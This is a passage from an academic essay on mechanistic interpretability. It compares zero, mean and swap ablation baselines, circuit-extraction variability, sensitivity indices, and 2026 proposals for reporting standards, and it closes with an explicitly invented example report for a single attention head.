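Larger effects can be less sensitive to the baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* covers six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions, in five models of two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it ranks the model's parts by importance and keeps the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit is the set of parts selected for at least half of the prompts. The study builds each circuit twice, once from attention heads and whole MLP layers, and once from individual MLP neurons.

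It then removes each circuit and measures the damage in two ways. *Necessity* is how much more accuracy the model loses than when a random set of parts of the same size and type is removed, as a share of its original accuracy. The *specificity gap* is how much more accuracy on a task drops when its own circuit is removed than when those of the other five tasks are, in percentage points. The mean-ablation rerun takes its averages over the task's corrupted prompts.

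| Parts, and method of ranking them | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

EAP-IG and RelP both use gradients to estimate the effect of swapping in corrupted activations. The main finding holds whichever method ranks the components. Circuits of heads and MLP layers matter to other tasks about as much as to their own, while circuits of neurons are much more specific. Effect sizes under the zero and average baselines also agree fairly well. For heads and MLP layers, the accuracy lost under the two baselines had a correlation of 0.97 across pairs of tasks. Necessity changed most for neurons ranked by RelP in the two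 Llama models. It fell from 0.48 under zeros to 0.39 under averages in one model, and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

This finding probably survives in part because a difference of about 30 points is harder to overturn than one of 2. The share of the model that runs on replacement values also matters, as it did with the condensed circuits. Makou and colleagues kept a circuit and replaced everything else, about 88 to 97 per cent of the edges in the four larger models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ablates a small circuit and leaves the rest of the model computing as usual, so the later layers receive mostly normal input under either baseline.

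The rerun tests the same circuits with a new baseline, but the search for those circuits used corrupted prompts in both cases. The rerun therefore does not show whether a search based on averages would have selected the same heads and neurons.

There is good reason to doubt it, because the circuits change considerably with the search method even when the prompts stay the same. The circuits of heads and MLP layers that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56 on average. Some of this disagreement may still come from the contrast, because RelP estimates effects on the corrupted prompt while EAP-IG averages over points between the two prompts, so the other components are in different states.

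### Different circuits under the same baseline

Circuits may differ even when the contrast is the same. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits 20 times per task, changing only the random starting point. Their method, DiscoGP, learns which edges to keep while the others carry zeros. On indirect object identification, the 20 circuits averaged 987 edges and almost always ranked the right name above the wrong one. Only 20 edges appeared in all of them, and 6,560 appeared in at least one.

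They then added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both had perfect accuracy and shared just 96 edges. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs found in this way overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent and always scored above 91 per cent.

Chen and colleagues argue that this variation is not noise, since every circuit performs well. They conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation, and that these mechanisms share no core for a search to converge on.

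Their own numbers are more compatible with a core than this suggests. GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges in their graph, and twenty random sets of 987 edges would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, let alone 20. The pair with 96 shared edges overlaps about twice as much as chance would predict, despite the penalty. When the researchers removed the first circuit of that pair from the full model, accuracy fell to about chance, 46 per cent, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's edges were still in place. Either those 96 edges are essential or the remaining edges interfere with one another. Either way, the second circuit does not act as an independent mechanism inside the intact model.

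Some of the variety may also be a product of zero ablation. Chen and colleagues intersected their circuits, searched what remained, and found a circuit with only three edges that picks the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. The edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the information that head 10.7 copies, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover. With its other inputs zeroed, it has no information about which words to attend to, so it presumably attends to all the earlier words equally. It would then lower the score of the repeated name twice and that of the indirect object once, leaving the indirect object ahead. If this explanation is right, the circuit solves the task by a method that the intact model does not use.

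They also offer a mathematical argument. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. There are so many possible circuits that some two with few edges in common must have nearly the same sum, and if the model prefers the right answer by a wide enough margin, those two will give the same answers. But the number of distinguishable outputs grows exponentially with the number of prompts, so the argument is strongest for small sets of prompts. It shows only that the two circuits agree with each other; their agreement with the full model is an assumption.

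The experiments with repeated searches are more persuasive, and they cover other methods too. ACDC examines the attention heads within a layer one at a time in an arbitrary order, although they run in parallel. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order and kept everything else the same, they got different circuits for the indirect-object task. With activations from corrupted prompts, 174 of the 608 edges found in any run appeared in every run. With zeros, 302 of 6,951 did, though the same threshold also gave circuits about six times as large. For another method, Edge Pruning, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when it had to match only the right answer and by 34 per cent when it had to match the model's whole output distribution. The amount of variation between runs therefore depends on both the baseline and the output measure, even when neither changes from one run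 to the next.

### Telling noise from a change of contrast

Two kinds of variation can make published circuits differ. *Extraction noise* is variation between runs that share a contrast but differ in random seed, order of search or sample of prompts. *Contrast-relative variation* comes from changing the contrast. Repeating the search reduces extraction noise, at least in part. When Makou and colleagues combined their three runs and kept the edges that appeared in most of them, accuracy rose by about 5 points. Repetition does not remove contrast-relative variation, because zero ablation and mean ablation measure different effects.

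In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5 per cent on average, and two from different bands by 36.6 per cent. Someone who extracted only one circuit for rare words and one for common words would find that almost two-thirds of the edges differed, and might attribute this to word frequency. But a second run on the same band would have produced almost as large a difference. The circuits still performed about equally well on each other's prompts, with accuracy on another run's data between 99 and 102 per cent of accuracy on their own.

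Makou and colleagues list three possible reasons why circuits vary. The search may be unstable, several small sets of edges may work equally well, or the model may use several pathways at once. They think their results support the first two and are compatible with the third. Chen and colleagues assert the third, but a circuit that works when everything else is set to zero might not be one the intact model relies on. Testing this would require removing several circuits from the model, separately and together.

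Noise of this kind is a problem for both sides of the dispute over baselines. Even if everyone agreed on a privileged baseline, different runs would still return different circuits. The same is true when a pluralist states a contrast. The contrast determines the effect of any given replacement, and so whether a particular set of edges reproduces the behaviour. But it does not determine a single set as "the circuit relative to this contrast", because many sets may pass the same test.

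Pluralists also have to show that changing the baseline makes a bigger difference than rerunning the search before they can count a disagreement between circuits as support for their view. The compiled transformer meets this condition because no random seed affects what its disputed edge does under each baseline. The same-band advantage in Pythia does not clearly meet it, because with only three repetitions the differences between baselines are hard to separate from the differences between runs.

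## What the gap between swapping and removing an activation reveals

In the Pythia experiments, a change of baseline cast doubt on a result, but such changes can also help show what a component does. Suppose that swapping a component's activation for one from another prompt does a lot of damage, while removing it does little. The component then probably sends information that differs between prompts, and later layers act on that information even when it is wrong. If removal does the damage and swapping does little, the component more likely supplies something that every prompt needs. A researcher who allowed only one baseline could not distinguish these possibilities.

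### A sensitivity index for components

Guo, Du and Chen's *Beyond Importance* (2026) builds a method on this comparison, called Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition. It adapts the Sobol index, a standard measure of how much each input contributes to the variation in a model's output. Suppose a model predicts the height of a river from rainfall, soil and the state of a dam. To find the index for rainfall, we keep the soil and the dam fixed, draw a new value for the rainfall, and measure how far the prediction moves. The index is the average squared movement divided by twice the variance of the predictions. The factor of two is needed because the squared difference between two independent draws of any quantity averages twice its variance. The index would be 1 if rainfall alone determined the prediction and 0 if rainfall made no difference.

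In the transformer version, a component takes the place of rainfall:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record *Y*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.
2. List the ten prompts most similar to it in *Y* and in how much each layer contributes to the output, and choose one as the donor.
3. Replace the vector that the component writes at the last token with the donor's, and record the new *Y*.
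4. Go back to the original run, replace the same vector with zeros, and record *Y* again.
5. Over all prompts, average the squared changes for each intervention and divide by 2Var(*Y*).
6. Subtract the index for zeros from the index for swaps.

Guo and colleagues call a component with a positive difference a content channel, and one with a negative difference a substrate. A true Sobol index cannot exceed 1, so they take higher values as a sign that the intervention pushed the network outside its normal range, and they do not interpret those values.

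The constant and varying parts of an activation show what the difference measures when *Y* depends linearly on the component. Let *K* be the amount that the constant part adds to *Y*, and *V* the variance of what the varying part adds. With donors drawn at random, the indices are:

- Swap: 2*V* / 2Var(*Y*)
- Zero: (*K*² + *V*) / 2Var(*Y*)
- Swap minus zero: (*V* − *K*²) / 2Var(*Y*)

Swapping counts *V* twice because the replacement varies as well as the original, so the difference is positive when the varying part is larger than the constant part. Guo and colleagues prove an approximate version of this doubling for matched donors, with error terms for nonlinearity. The table applies the formulas to the three invented components from the discussion of the compiled transformer, with their activations on two prompts in brackets.

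| Component | Swap | Zero | Mean | Swap − zero | Swap − mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (4, 4) | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Signal (3, −3) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Mixed (5, 1) | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.08 | −0.10 | +0.08 |

Subtracting the zero-ablation index from the swapping index separates the constant from the signal, as intended. But the mixed component counts as a substrate if removal means setting the activation to zero, and as a content channel if it means replacing the activation with its average. Subtracting the mean-ablation index can never give a negative number here, because that index is *V* / 2Var(*Y*), half the swapping index.

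### Factual recall in GPT-2 small

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 500 pairs of factual prompts. They divided the model into 24 groups, made up of the attention heads and the MLP in each of its 12 layers. The first MLP layer had the highest swap index, 0.181, compared with 0.078 when its output was replaced with zeros. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model's first choice is "Yahoo". When they inserted this layer's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell to 95th place.

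Standard importance measures had ranked the same layer between 9th and 13th, with zero ablation putting it 9th. Guo and colleagues conclude that deletion understates the layer's importance, but the layer still ranks first when they compute their own index with zeros or averages. The 9th place seems to come from averaging the drop in *Y*, which lets increases and decreases cancel. If removing a component raises *Y* by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the others, the average drop is 0 but the average squared change is 4. Squaring the changes is therefore enough to move this layer to the top without swapping, and swapping adds the comparison with removal.

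They repeated the test with averages on the same pairs to check that their classification does not depend on the method of removal. The second row covers the attention heads of layer 9, the other group they focus on.

| Group | Swap | Zero | Mean | Swap − zero | Swap − mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP layer | 0.170 | 0.078 | 0.103 | +0.092 | +0.067 |
| Layer 9 attention | 0.038 | 0.009 | 0.027 | +0.029 | +0.011 |

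Both differences stay positive, but this is a weak check, because in the linear case swap minus mean is positive for anything that varies. Although mean ablation is described as the gentler removal, it changed the output more than zeroing did in both groups, clearly for the attention heads and less certainly for the MLP layer. This cannot happen in the linear formulas, where the effect of zeroing is the effect of mean ablation plus *K*². At least one of the simplifying assumptions therefore fails for these components, and the difference may not compare the varying part with the constant part as directly as the theory suggests.

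When Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP layer's output with random noise as a control, the index was 0.101, compared with 0.078 for zeros. The same rule would therefore classify the layer as a content channel, even though noise carries no information about any prompt. A positive difference may show only that zeros disrupt the later layers less than an unfamiliar vector does. The better evidence for content is that real activations from other factual prompts had a much larger effect than noise.

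The most informative experiment varied what the donor prompt had in common with the original. When the donor differed in both subject and relation, the first MLP layer had an index of 0.214. The index fell to 0.081 when the prompts shared a relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject. For the attention heads of layer 9, sharing a subject lowered the index from 0.067 to 0.014, and sharing a relation hardly changed it. The first MLP layer is thus sensitive mainly to the relation, and the layer 9 heads mainly to the subject. This fits Agarwal's finding, in other models, that patches to the relation take effect in earlier layers than patches to the entity. A single baseline would have given one number for each component, without showing which part of the prompt the component was sensitive to.

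The classification also depends on the task. On indirect object identification, the difference was +0.446 for the layer 9 attention heads and −0.122 for the first MLP layer, so the MLP layer changed from content channel to substrate. Guo and colleagues accept this and say the sign describes a component's role under a given task and set of donors.

They also used the indices to prune the model, keeping two of 24 groups and zeroing the rest at the last token. With the two groups that had the highest swap index, the pruned model ranked the right answer above the wrong one on 70.0 per cent of prompts, against 91.2 per cent for the intact model. With the two groups whose zeroing lowered *Y* most, it did so on 57.4 per cent, no better than with random pairs. When they kept eight groups, the two rankings did equally well.

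### Choosing a removal to fit the question

If swaps, zeros and averages measure different things, researchers need a reason to choose one. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) give one in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of the attention heads that become active when further training teaches a model to reason through mathematics problems. Mean ablation leaves a head's average output in place and zeroing does not, so the two methods "probe different notions of importance". Averages suit prompts that share a template, because the average is then taken over similar sentences. Park and colleagues used open-ended problems that differ in length, topic and stage of reasoning, and found it hard to say what the average should cover. They also wanted to know how switching off a group of heads completely affects benchmark scores, so they used zeros. They interpret a large drop in scores only as evidence that the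 model needs the heads under complete removal.

Their second reason is less convincing. In a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they mean-ablated five reasoning heads and, separately, five heads from the original model's circuit. Both ablations lowered the score on a mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50, and they rejected mean ablation partly because it hardly distinguished the groups. But the variation in the two groups' outputs may matter equally, and a baseline is not better just because it separates them. When they used zeros instead, the score on the same competition fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the original ones. Zeros did separate the groups, but the original heads mattered more.

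Replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with averages can have different effects, depending on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods across grammatical tasks. In five models whose units have average activations close to zero, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports similar losses for five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with averages. This also limits the swap-minus-zero test. When the constant part of an activation is negligible, the linear formula gives a positive difference for any component that varies, so the sign doesn't distinguish between kinds of components.

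### Heads that matter but do not transfer

The studies above infer what a component does from the damage that interventions cause. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how far such inferences can go, using attention heads in three models of seven to eight billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke collected four kinds of evidence:

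1. *Necessity*: zeroing the head harms one kind of question more than the others.
2. *Decodability*: a simple classifier can tell from the head's output what the prompt asks for.
3. *Repair*: after zeroing, restoring the head's own activation on the same prompt undoes the damage.
4. *Transfer*: inserting the head's activation from a prompt that asks for one operation makes the model perform that operation on a prompt that asks for another.

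In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on questions about clock times, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. The leading head is in the first layer, and restoring its activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Quirke then moved this head's activation from a prompt about adding hours into one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the donor prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the donor asked for the same operation as the receiving prompt. Scores for irrelevant and impossible answers rose as well. The head had carried something over from the donor prompt, but nothing specific to addition.

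Other heads failed differently. One head in Llama 3 mattered for questions about digits, and restoring it at the prompt's tokens repaired all the damage from removing it, but swapping in its activation from another prompt changed the donor answer's log-probability by only 0.001. Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests with repair at the prompt's tokens, but none passed the fourth. The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

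Comparing swapping with zeroing helps explain the two failures. Zeroing the digit head did damage and swapping it did almost none, which is the pattern of a substrate. The head may supply something that every prompt of this kind needs. Swapping the clock-time head had a large effect, so the head sends information that varies, but the control shows that this information is not the operation. A classifier could still read the kind of question from either head, because different kinds of question use different words. It did at least as well on randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

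The transfer test may also be too demanding. The receiving prompt still states its own operation, and all the other heads still process it, so one head's activation may fail to override them even if it carries the operation. Quirke's positive controls make this a serious possibility. Adding a vector known to represent a task raised Qwen's success from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Overriding did work in a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, where the success rate rose from 0.04 to 0.94, but only one of three training runs produced a representation that allowed the test. Quirke therefore concludes only that the first three kinds of evidence do not imply the fourth, not that the models lack a transferable representation of the operation.

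### From mattering to having a role

Making the replacement and comparing its effect with those of suitable controls is enough to show that a component matters relative to a contrast. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) does this for GPT-2 small on prompts that repeat a sequence of words. Zeroing the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right continuation by 0.412 on new prompts, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five. But the evidence that those heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078) and became weaker with more prompts (p = 0.274). Four of the five are in the first two layers, and none is head 5.5, the induction head from the indirect-object circuit, although induction heads do this kind of copying. Huang rightly declines to say that the five heads perform the copying.

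A claim about a role has to predict the results of several contrasts. Wang and colleagues met this standard with two tests of the heads that signal the repeated name's position, which together justify the claim about position better than any single effect could. The direction of the change matters too. Agarwal's patches made models answer the donor's question about the original country, which shows that the activation conveys which relation to look up. Guo and colleagues measured only the size of the change, so their results support the narrower claim that the first MLP layer is sensitive to the relation.

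A single large effect under zeroing does not establish a component's role, because almost any role, including general upkeep of the prompt's representation, could produce one. A positive difference between swapping and zeroing is not enough either, since noise can produce one. Even evidence of necessity, decodability and repair together does not settle whether the component carries the operation or only something that accompanies it. A failed transfer counts against the role only if a component known to have that role would have passed under the same conditions.

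This supports contrast pluralism, because no single baseline could have produced the evidence for any of the surviving roles. But the role itself need not be relative to one of the contrasts. The first MLP layer is a content channel in factual recall and a substrate in indirect object identification, and one simple role might explain both results: at the last token, the layer may mainly process the last word. In factual prompts, that word often varies with the relation ("by" or "in", for example), so a swap inserts the wrong word. The indirect-object prompts all end in "to", so a swap changes little, while zeroing removes something the model needs. Researchers could test this by swapping only between factual prompts that end in the same word but ask about different relations. The swap index should fall sharply if the layer mainly processes the last word, and stay high if it represents the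 relation itself.

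## What papers are asked to report

Readers can judge an experiment that involves swapping activations between prompts only if the paper states which activations the researchers swapped and how they chose them. In 2026 several groups made proposals about what interpretability papers should report. Most of these proposals would make a paper's contrasts easier to see, though none is meant as a defense of contrast pluralism.

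### The proposals compared

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (February 2026) asked authors to specify three things. The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly, such as the average change in the logit difference when a certain activation replaces a head's own. The *intervention class* is the set of manipulations needed to estimate it. The *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that the evidence does not distinguish. They illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

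In the compiled transformer, for example, swaps between prompts cannot distinguish an edge that supplies the tokens' positions from one that supplies nothing the head uses. A paper that used only swaps would have to list both explanations as open.

Joshi and colleagues also sort claims by the kind of evidence they need, using Judea Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Patching head 9.6, for example, supports the claim that intervening on this head changes the model's behaviour under the tested conditions. It does not show that the head is *the* mechanism or that the result will hold for all similar prompts. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. They had to decide for themselves which level verbs such as "encodes" belonged to, and they concede that some of this wording may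 be mere convention.

Their third level concerns what would have happened on one particular run. They call such claims largely unverifiable without further structure, but the claims are easier to check in a neural network than this suggests, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with any activation replaced. The phrase "if this activation had been different" leaves the replacement value open. Once the researcher specifies that value and what else stays fixed, the rerun gives the answer.

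In May, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a separate paper under the same label, proposed a rule borrowed from econometrics, where authors who claim a cause usually state what must be true for their data to reveal it. Authors of interpretability papers should:

1. state in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
2. name the strategy that connects the evidence to the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section;
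4. for each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

For activation patching, they suggest stating three assumptions: that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the output measure captures the behaviour. They do not list the baseline, although the second assumption may hold for one baseline and fail for another. An author could follow all five rules without saying whether the replacement was zeros or an average.

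In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (June 2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues came closer to asking for the baseline. Their example reporting standard covers the intervention, the ablation settings, the thresholds, the datasets and the code, in a format that lets an auditor recompute the results. They also suggest that auditors repeat experiments with other corruptions, output measures, random seeds and sets of prompts. They hope researchers will debate and revise such guidelines on a shared platform, and they do not want anyone to treat a checklist as proof of quality.

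Lan and colleagues work through an imaginary audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the patching results, then find that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", several components that had seemed important have little effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the study's main claim. But they approve the corrupted prompts after checking only that the text reads naturally and that the model does worse on it, and they never try a second corruption, though their own general procedure recommends it.

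In November, Hu and colleagues proposed five principles for inferring mechanisms. Underlying them all is a further principle, that researchers should ask how much a conclusion about a mechanism depends on the way they measured before they draw it. They also ask researchers to state the operation they think a component performs, and to predict which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. They use an example from zebra finches to separate causal relevance from causal role, and it also shows why the choice of intervention matters. Briefly silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song at once, but destroying the region permanently causes only a temporary deficit, so someone who ran just one of these experiments could easily misjudge what the region contributes.

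| Proposal | Baseline | Rival explanations | Further tests | Transfer to new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Part of the intervention class | List those the evidence leaves open | Patch in both directions | State the conditions |
| Lin and Liu | Not mentioned | Covered only through the assumptions | Test or stress the assumptions | Not mentioned |
| Lan and colleagues | Publish the ablation settings | Test alternative hypotheses | Vary corruptions, measures, seeds and prompts | Test on shifted data |
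| Hu and colleagues | One of the measurement choices to consider | Design interventions that separate them | Compare levels of description | Look for what stays the same |

The proposals complement each other because publishing the ablation settings identifies the contrast, while reporting the equivalence class shows what the contrast did not settle.

### An audit of stated assumptions

Lin and Liu support their proposal with an audit of ten papers, chosen to cover the main methods. One coder read the papers and found that none had a dedicated section on assumptions. Six discussed assumptions in part and four stated none. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it, and three did so with caveats. The two papers that distinguished the score from the causal claim were both critiques of existing methods.

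Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. They judged that 19 or 26 of the papers gave a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions 57 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Lin and Liu regard the zero out of 30 as their firmest result, but the coders in that audit had only each paper's title, abstract and publication details. They could not have seen a section in the main text, so the audit adds almost no evidence about whether papers include one. The zero out of ten is better evidence because that coder searched the main texts, but ten chosen papers cannot show how common the omission is, as Lin and Liu acknowledge.

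A paper that has no section on a problem may still have addressed it. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers and tested whether their circuit still matched the model when they knocked out the same heads in both, although Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. A numbered list would have made these experiments easier to find.

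### A disturbance of the same size

Some of the damage from an ablation may come from the size of the disturbance alone, as the shuffled disturbances in image classifiers suggested. The control behind that result comes from *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. Mean ablation in effect adds a vector to the residual stream, the average output minus the actual one. The *size-matched null* adds the same vector with its coordinates shuffled, so (3, −1, 0) might become (0, 3, −1). The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but it is no longer related to what the component computed. A second kind of null flips the signs of randomly chosen coordinates.

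The *content effect* is the model's accuracy under the null minus its accuracy under the real ablation. In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating one block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than for any other block, so a standard analysis would call it the most important. The shuffled null lowered accuracy by 1.29 points, which gives a content effect of −0.16, not significant after correction for the number of blocks. The drop mainly shows that the network is fragile at that point. However, removing all six attention blocks together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, against 7.8 for matched nulls that used the same shuffle throughout each stage of the network. Together, these blocks carry something the model needs that testing them one at a time did not reveal.

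Because the intact model's accuracy cancels out of the content effect, the effect compares two replacements, neither of which is the component's own activation. Pluralists can accept this as one more contrast, which tests whether the direction of the disturbance matters, given its size. A large content effect shows that the direction matters but does not identify what the component conveys.

The null can also be a poor baseline. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled vectors reduced performance by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4, perhaps because shuffling moves large values into coordinates that are usually small. A single shuffle can also be misleading. In the first block of another classifier, the content effect was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with the average of ten. The study uses language models only to check a different method, so it does not show how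 much of the damage measured in circuits like the one for identifying indirect objects comes from the size of the change alone.

### Sampling interventions from a declared distribution

A different weakness of most ablation results is that they come as a single number with no interval. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the reported number as an estimate of an average:

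θ = E[ *Y*(*X*, *I*) ]

*X* is a prompt and *I* is an intervention, each drawn from its own declared distribution, and *Y* is a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching, *Y* can be the fraction of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that a patch closes. An author who reports θ has to state which population of prompts and replacements it describes.

If a researcher fixes the number of samples *n* in advance, a 95 per cent interval extends at most √(ln(2/0.05) / (2*n*)) on either side of the estimate, which is 0.030 for 2,000 samples. This guarantee fails if the researcher stops when the results look good. Asiaee therefore spreads the permitted 5 per cent error over every possible stopping point, allowing 6 × 0.05 / (π²*n*²) at sample *n*. These amounts add up to 0.05, so the interval remains valid whenever the researcher stops. At 2,000 samples, however, it widens to 0.070.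 A more elaborate method narrows the interval when the scores vary little. For circuits in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, it gave about 0.005.

Asiaee also allows researchers to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. They then weight each result to correct for sampling that intervention more or less often than the declared distribution would, so the estimate still applies to that distribution. Targeting helped little in the tests. To show that a simplified network was unfaithful, plain sampling needed a median of 88 samples and the better of the two targeted methods needed 118. Plain sampling was clearly faster at confirming high fidelity.

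The results depend heavily on the declared interventions. In one experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in a layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, then replaced some of the remaining units' activations with those from another image. The reduced network agreed with the original on 99.0 per cent of trials when each unit's activation was replaced one time in ten, but on only 68.9 per cent when half were replaced on average. Asiaee therefore recommends reporting results for a small family of intervention distributions, which is close to what a pluralist would ask for.

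As Asiaee says, a narrow interval does not make the question a good one. The circuits in GPT-2 small had from 3 to 13 heads, and all recovered between 95.9 and 97.2 per cent of the clean behaviour, so the score hardly distinguishes them. The score also caps recovery at 100 per cent, so a circuit that overshoots on every prompt would get a perfect score. The circuit that Miller and colleagues tested often overshot.

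### When a finding transfers

Joshi and colleagues take the idea of *transportability* from causal inference. An effect found in one setting transports to another if someone can justify applying it there, given how the two differ. A vector that makes a model more honest on one set of prompts may fail on other prompts or in another model, and edits to a model's knowledge have failed when users rephrased the question. Joshi and colleagues hope that researchers will learn to predict which prompts an edit will work on before they make it, but they present this as an open problem.

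Even within one model, an ablation effect can change in a new setting because the component produces different activations, the rest of the network responds differently to them, or the baseline itself changes. A changed baseline is easy to miss in mean ablation, because the method has the same name even when the average is taken over different data. This problem arose in the MambaVision experiments when the images were enlarged from 224 to 384 pixels. The content effect was 0.23 points with averages recomputed for the larger images. The old averages gave −0.005, which would have suggested that the blocks' content did not matter.

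Authors should report where the baseline came from and whether they recomputed it. Readers cannot predict the effect on new prompts from the effect on the original ones alone, just as they could not predict recovery rates in one hospital from the share of variation that dose explained in another. Measurements at several points of the response function, together with the activations in the new setting, allow better predictions, but these can still fail because the rest of the network may be in a different state.

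### A study that ran zero ablation only

Huang's October study of attention heads in GPT-2 small already follows much of this advice. Huang chose the five heads that mattered most for copying on 100 prompts and tested them on another 100. On the second set, zeroing a chosen head lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, with an interval from 0.353 to 0.474. Huang also compared the chosen heads with random heads and, as a second control, with heads from the same layers, which had an average effect of 0.051.

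The study also states that it used only zero ablation. Huang notes that part of the effect may occur because zeros are unusual for the model, and that mean ablation or resampling would have been a natural check. A reader therefore knows that the five heads matter relative to zeros, and that nobody has tested whether they matter relative to anything else.

"Zero ablation" is ambiguous. A matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer before the layer writes to the residual stream. Huang audited an existing program that set some of the numbers to zero after this mixing, which removes a little of many heads instead of isolating one. When Huang compared this with zeroing a head before the mixing, the two methods' effects for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Publishing the code, as Lan and colleagues ask,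 would let others catch such an error, but naming the baseline would not.

### An invented report for one head

Suppose a researcher suspects that an attention head helps a model identify the indirect object. All the prompts have the pattern "John and Mary … John", so the second name is always the right answer. The researcher measures the *lead*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averages 3.50 in the intact model.

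Before testing the head, the researcher states the main contrast, which is between the head's own activation and the activation it has when "Mary" is the repeated name. The report covers 500 prompts that were not used to choose the head. The effect is how much the lead falls when the second activation replaces the first.

| The head's own activation rather than … | Question answered | Effect | Interval |
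|---|---|---|---|
| its activation when the other name repeats (main contrast) | Does the head help the model choose between the two names? | 1.80 | 1.66 to 1.94 |
| its activation on a prompt with new names in the same pattern | Does it matter to the answer which names the head has seen? | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| its average over equal numbers of prompts that repeat the first name and the second | How much does the lead depend on the head's output varying? | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
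| zeros | How much does the lead depend on the head writing anything? | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.82 |

Each interval has 98.75 per cent coverage, so the chance that any of the four misses its true value is at most 5 per cent. As a control, the researcher shuffled the coordinates of the disturbance in the main contrast ten times. The shuffled versions lowered the lead by 0.12 on average, so the size of the disturbance explains little of the 1.80 drop.

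The four effects are consistent with one another. The average lies halfway between the head's activations on the two kinds of prompt, and its effect is half that of the swap, as expected if the later layers respond linearly. Zeros do less harm than the average because they remove the head's slight constant preference for the first name, which is always the wrong answer here, while the average keeps it.

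The table supports this sentence about the head's role: *On new prompts of this pattern, giving the head the activation it has when the other name repeats lowers the right name's lead by about 1.8, whereas giving it the activation from a prompt with new names in the same pattern changes the lead by about 0.1 at most.*

This evidence does not support the claim "this head identifies the indirect object", because other heads may do the same job and the prompts cover only one order of names. It also does not show whether the head signals the position of the repeated name or of the name that appears once. With only two names, each position determines the other, so the two explanations belong to the same equivalence class and the paper should list both. Prompts with a third name could separate them.

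The last two rows add little to the sentence, but they would help readers with other questions. A reader who wants to know how badly the model would do with the head switched off needs the 0.70, even though it would be a serious underestimate of the head's part in choosing between the names.

### Objections to reporting several baselines

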